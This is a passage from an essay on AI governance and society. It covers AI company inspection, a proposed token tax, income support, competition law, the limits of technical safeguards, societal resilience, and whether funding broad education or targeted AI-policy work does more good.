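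In the United States, outside inspection of AI companies still depends largely on their consent, whereas bank examiners can see a bank's books without permission. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes how four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up its research. Anthropic then removed the most important evidence from the published report because it could have helped competitors, so even well-educated outsiders cannot check the conclusion.

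Laws can also go out of date. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, an essay by the philosopher Will MacAskill, suggests that major new laws on AI should expire unless legislators renew them. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, similarly began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones after five years. They found it easier to bring in hesitant governments because nobody had to commit for good. Renewal dates would regularly give voters and journalists a chance to ask whether a law was working, though companies could also use them to lobby against it.

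### Taxes, payments and competition

Governments will need new sources of revenue if labour's share of income falls. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, give a formula, from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, for the most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of GDP:

maximum revenue = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when taxes on it rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46 per cent of GDP when capital receives 40 per cent of income, but under 10 per cent when it receives 90 per cent. Better education would raise this maximum only if it raised labour's share, which it could not do for long once machines could do all the work.

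Irwin and colleagues propose a token tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text that language models read and write, and AI companies already charge for them. The seller would pay a share of its token revenue, say 10 per cent, to the government of the customer's country, so Kenya could collect tax on Kenyans' use of an American model. Most countries have no large AI company to tax, and this would give them a share of the income.

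Cloud companies, which run most of the models, would check token counts externally. Where they could not, the government would assume a standard figure for that kind of model. As a last resort, auditors would examine the model itself. Irwin and colleagues accept that people who run models on their own computers would be hard to tax, and that countries with powerful AI industries might block the whole scheme. The scheme would need more auditors who understand AI, but hardly anything from the general public.

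The tax might raise too little to replace taxes on work. To avoid discouraging investment, it would apply only to AI sold to final consumers, not to AI sold between businesses, so a company that replaced its accountants with AI would pay nothing. If households spent 2 per cent of national income on AI services, a 10 per cent tax would raise 0.2 per cent of national income. A general sales tax would raise more, because it would also cover everything that firms made with AI.

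Irwin and colleagues want governments to act before they come to depend on AI companies for revenue, because governments with that kind of income can neglect their citizens, as oil states can. They overstate the comparison by writing that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, since Oman built schools and clinics with its oil money. But they are right about the timing, because workers have the most influence while the government still needs their labour.

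Income support can help people whom retraining cannot, but its cost depends on how many people need it. If wages make up 55 per cent of national income and a tenth of workers on average pay lose their jobs, replacing half their pay costs 2.75 per cent of national income. If half of all workers lose their jobs, it costs nearly 14 per cent. A rich country could afford the smaller amount with ordinary taxes, but the larger would probably need new taxes on capital or consumption.

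RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports on 26 games, held between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, business leaders and researchers acted out an economic crisis caused by AGI. In nearly every game, players warned that whole categories of workers could lose their jobs faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. RAND recommends that governments monitor the job market as it changes and authorise in advance emergency payments that begin when job losses pass a set level. It also suggests trials of a universal basic income and shorter working weeks. The games show what informed people expect to go wrong in an imagined crisis, which is useful for planning but is not evidence that the crisis will happen.

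A payment system that starts automatically could work within weeks, sooner than any course could help. But payments alone would leave people dependent on the government and would not give a 25-year-old anything to do. A good general education might help people make better use of their free time and organise to defend the payments, though there is little direct evidence for either.

Competition law could stop a few companies from keeping most of the gains from AI. Authorities can block mergers, make a dominant firm share its data or, in the extreme, break it up, but they are slow. The American government sued Google over its search engine in October 2020. A judge ruled in August 2024 that the company had broken the law, and in September 2025 he ordered it to share some data with rivals but did not make it sell its browser. ChatGPT had appeared two years after the case began, so the judge had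 to take account of a changed market. He and the officials who argued the case needed to understand the technology well enough to do that.

More competition can also weaken other protections. It spreads power and keeps prices low, but each additional developer of advanced models gives regulators another organization to inspect and attackers another one to steal from. MacAskill recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers so that nobody can take control of all of it through a single hidden loyalty. For models that could help someone build a biological weapon, a few closely watched developers may be safer than many.

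### When safeguards fail

Technical safeguards apply where education is weakest. Developers can train models to refuse dangerous requests, restrict who can use them and limit what even their own executives can change. A model that refused to help with a coup would serve the same purpose as a soldier who disobeys an unlawful order.

However, people can often remove technical safeguards. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone with a copy of a model can cheaply train its safeguards away, that thieves can steal models, and that some developers never add safeguards. Capable models also become cheaper to build. GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing in 2020, and two years later another company said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained models using more computing than GPT-3.

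Even a small leak can greatly raise the risk. In the earlier example of 100 attackers, a strong safeguard cut the chance of a catastrophe to about 5 per cent. If ten of the attackers could get a copy of the model without the safeguard, the chance would rise to 43 per cent. Society would then need other defences that make attacks fail whichever model the attacker uses.

Bernardi and colleagues call such measures "adaptation", which they define more narrowly than usual as anything that reduces the harm from AI without changing what AI can do or who has it. In their scheme, society can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. A company worried about fake emails to its staff could avoid some of them by keeping staff contact details private. It could defend itself by warning staff about suspicious messages and letting very few people open the most sensitive files. To limit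 the damage from a break-in, it could keep false documents on its servers so that a thief would not know which documents were real.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest ways to avoid, defend against and remedy election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control to AI decision-makers. Their summary of these measures mentions teaching the public only once, in the form of awareness campaigns before elections. The other suggestions include backup power for hospitals, criminal penalties, rigorous audits and, in extreme cases, rerunning an election. Almost all of these need competent staff, but few need an educated population. Bernardi and colleagues offer the measures as examples and do not claim that each would work. They also mention phishing training, which has had poor results in trials.

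Bernardi and colleagues define a society's resilience as its capacity to keep repeating three steps: identify a risk, choose a response, then carry it out and measure the result. Broad education plausibly helps with the third step. Most countries took decades to act on smoking after scientists understood its dangers. Bernardi and colleagues list shared understanding, capable institutions and cooperation between countries among the things such action requires. One of their nine recommendations is AI literacy for industry leaders and officials as well as the public.

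Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put resilience at the centre of their approach and call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will set the pace at which society changes. Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, whereas some people conclude that AI will change little and others that superintelligence will remove the obstacle.

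Their essay announces a new research organisation, so it mostly describes planned work rather than results. If they are right about the pace, education has more time to help and also more to do, because slow-moving hospitals and ministries need staff who can redesign their procedures. But they stress institutional reform, and educated staff cannot change rules they have no authority over. A society with excellent schools could still take ten years to approve a drug for that reason.

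### Where extra money would do most

Supporters of broad work often appeal to history. Besides Beckstead's would-be inventor of the telephone, the EA Forum entry quotes the writer Brian Tomasik, who imagines someone in 1800 trying to do as much good as possible. That person would not have known most of modern economics, physics or biology, and would almost certainly have picked the wrong specific cause. Promoting peace, better institutions and careful thought would have been safer. The writer Gwern Branwen imagines an Englishman in 1500 who wants to prevent the end of the world and so spends his life studying the Devil.

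These examples show that it is hard to prepare for dangers centuries away. Toby Ord replies that we can already name the technologies behind today's gravest risks, and this is true of AI. Targeted work on known dangers also has a good record. A vaccination campaign eradicated smallpox, and a treaty on a specific group of chemicals has allowed the ozone layer to begin recovering. Broad work accounts for more of human progress partly because many more people have done it, so its larger share does not show that it achieves more per person.

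The argument from uncertainty is better, and a simple calculation shows when it holds. Suppose broad work would reduce the harm from any challenge by 3 per cent, while targeted work for the same money would halve the harm from one challenge and do nothing about the others. If each challenge would do equal harm and only one will occur, targeted work is better whenever the chance of having picked the right one is above 3/50, or 6 per cent. The person in 1500 could not have been that confident about any challenge, but someone who works on AI misuse in 2026 probably can be. Broad work is better for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

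Targeted work may also have deadlines. A rule on who controls military AI is much more useful if it is adopted before the army starts using the technology, whereas a good school is about as useful whenever it opens. Schools can probably still be improved in ten years, when it may be too late to write the rule, so it makes sense to do some of the targeted work first even if both are equally valuable.

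Ord also argues that targeted interventions are neglected, so an additional dollar spent on them should do more good. He estimated in 2020 that broad interventions received tens of thousands of times more money. Education is the largest part of this difference. World output is well over $110 trillion a year. Governments spend roughly 4 per cent of it on education, and families add a good deal more, so the total is probably above $5 trillion a year.

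In *If AI thinks for us, democracy will suffer* (Palfrey, 2026), John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, describes Humanity AI, a $500 million initiative supported by ten funders. It will begin with democracy and education. The world spends that much on education in less than an hour, and dividing it among the world's roughly 1.5 billion pupils and students would give each about 33 cents. At $250,000 a year per inspector, including equipment, the same money would pay for 200 AI inspectors for ten years, more than five times the size of the EU's unit.

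A rough calculation shows how much neglect could matter. It assumes that each doubling of a cause's funding does as much good as the previous one, and that targeted work receives $250 million, a 20,000th of what education receives. An additional $500 million would triple the budget for targeted work but raise education's by only 0.01 per cent. For the two gifts to do equal good, doubling education spending would have to do about 11,000 times as much good as doubling targeted spending. Ord's ratio is for work against existential risks in general, and spending on AI safety has grown since 2020, so the true figure is probably lower, but it would have to be far lower to change the conclusion.

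The calculation assumes that schools would spend an extra dollar for education the way they spend the rest, but a careful donor would spend it differently. A trial that showed how to stop pupils from handing their homework to a chatbot might cost $5 million and influence how governments spend billions. Training AI inspectors would also count as education, and it would be as neglected as other targeted work. The argument from neglect therefore counts against donating to general school funding, but much less against paying for training in scarce skills or research on teaching.

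It is even less informative about what governments should do with the money they already spend. Most school spending pays for things the country wants anyway. If a better mathematics curriculum costs no more than the old one, it can be worth adopting even if it benefits AI policy less than a safety law would. Countries can have both, and if a minister had to choose between them, the reason would usually be limited parliamentary time rather than money.

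### Education that is quick enough

Only education for adults who already hold some responsibility can compete with laws, institutions and technical safeguards on speed. Officials who buy or inspect AI systems are the clearest case, because there are few of them, as the EU's small evaluation unit shows, and each decision they make affects many people. No trial seems to have tested whether a course on AI changes what officials decide. The nearest evidence is the experiment with Brazilian mayors and tax reminders, which involved a much easier decision.

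Judges and journalists matter because they can check officials. Dutch judges failed to do so for years in the childcare benefits scandal. A judge does not need to understand how a risk-scoring program works to ask how often it is wrong, who has tested it and whether the accused can see the evidence. A country of 50 million people might have 10,000 judges. Giving them all a three-day course would take 30,000 working days, about what 140 people work in a year, and could be done within months. Reporters could learn to read a safety report in about the same time, though many newspapers could not spare the staff.

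At the rate METR estimates, the length of tasks AI can complete grows tenfold in a year. These courses should therefore focus on knowledge that stays useful for longer, such as how to question an error rate, what a company has to disclose and when to call in a specialist. Short updates could cover the rest.

Retraining mathematicians or security engineers as inspectors takes longer, and today's supply of both depends on school reforms from decades ago. Many of them could earn several times as much at the companies they inspect. If a third of a 36-person unit left each year, it would have to train 12 people a year just to stay the same size. Paying the existing staff better might build skill faster than another course.
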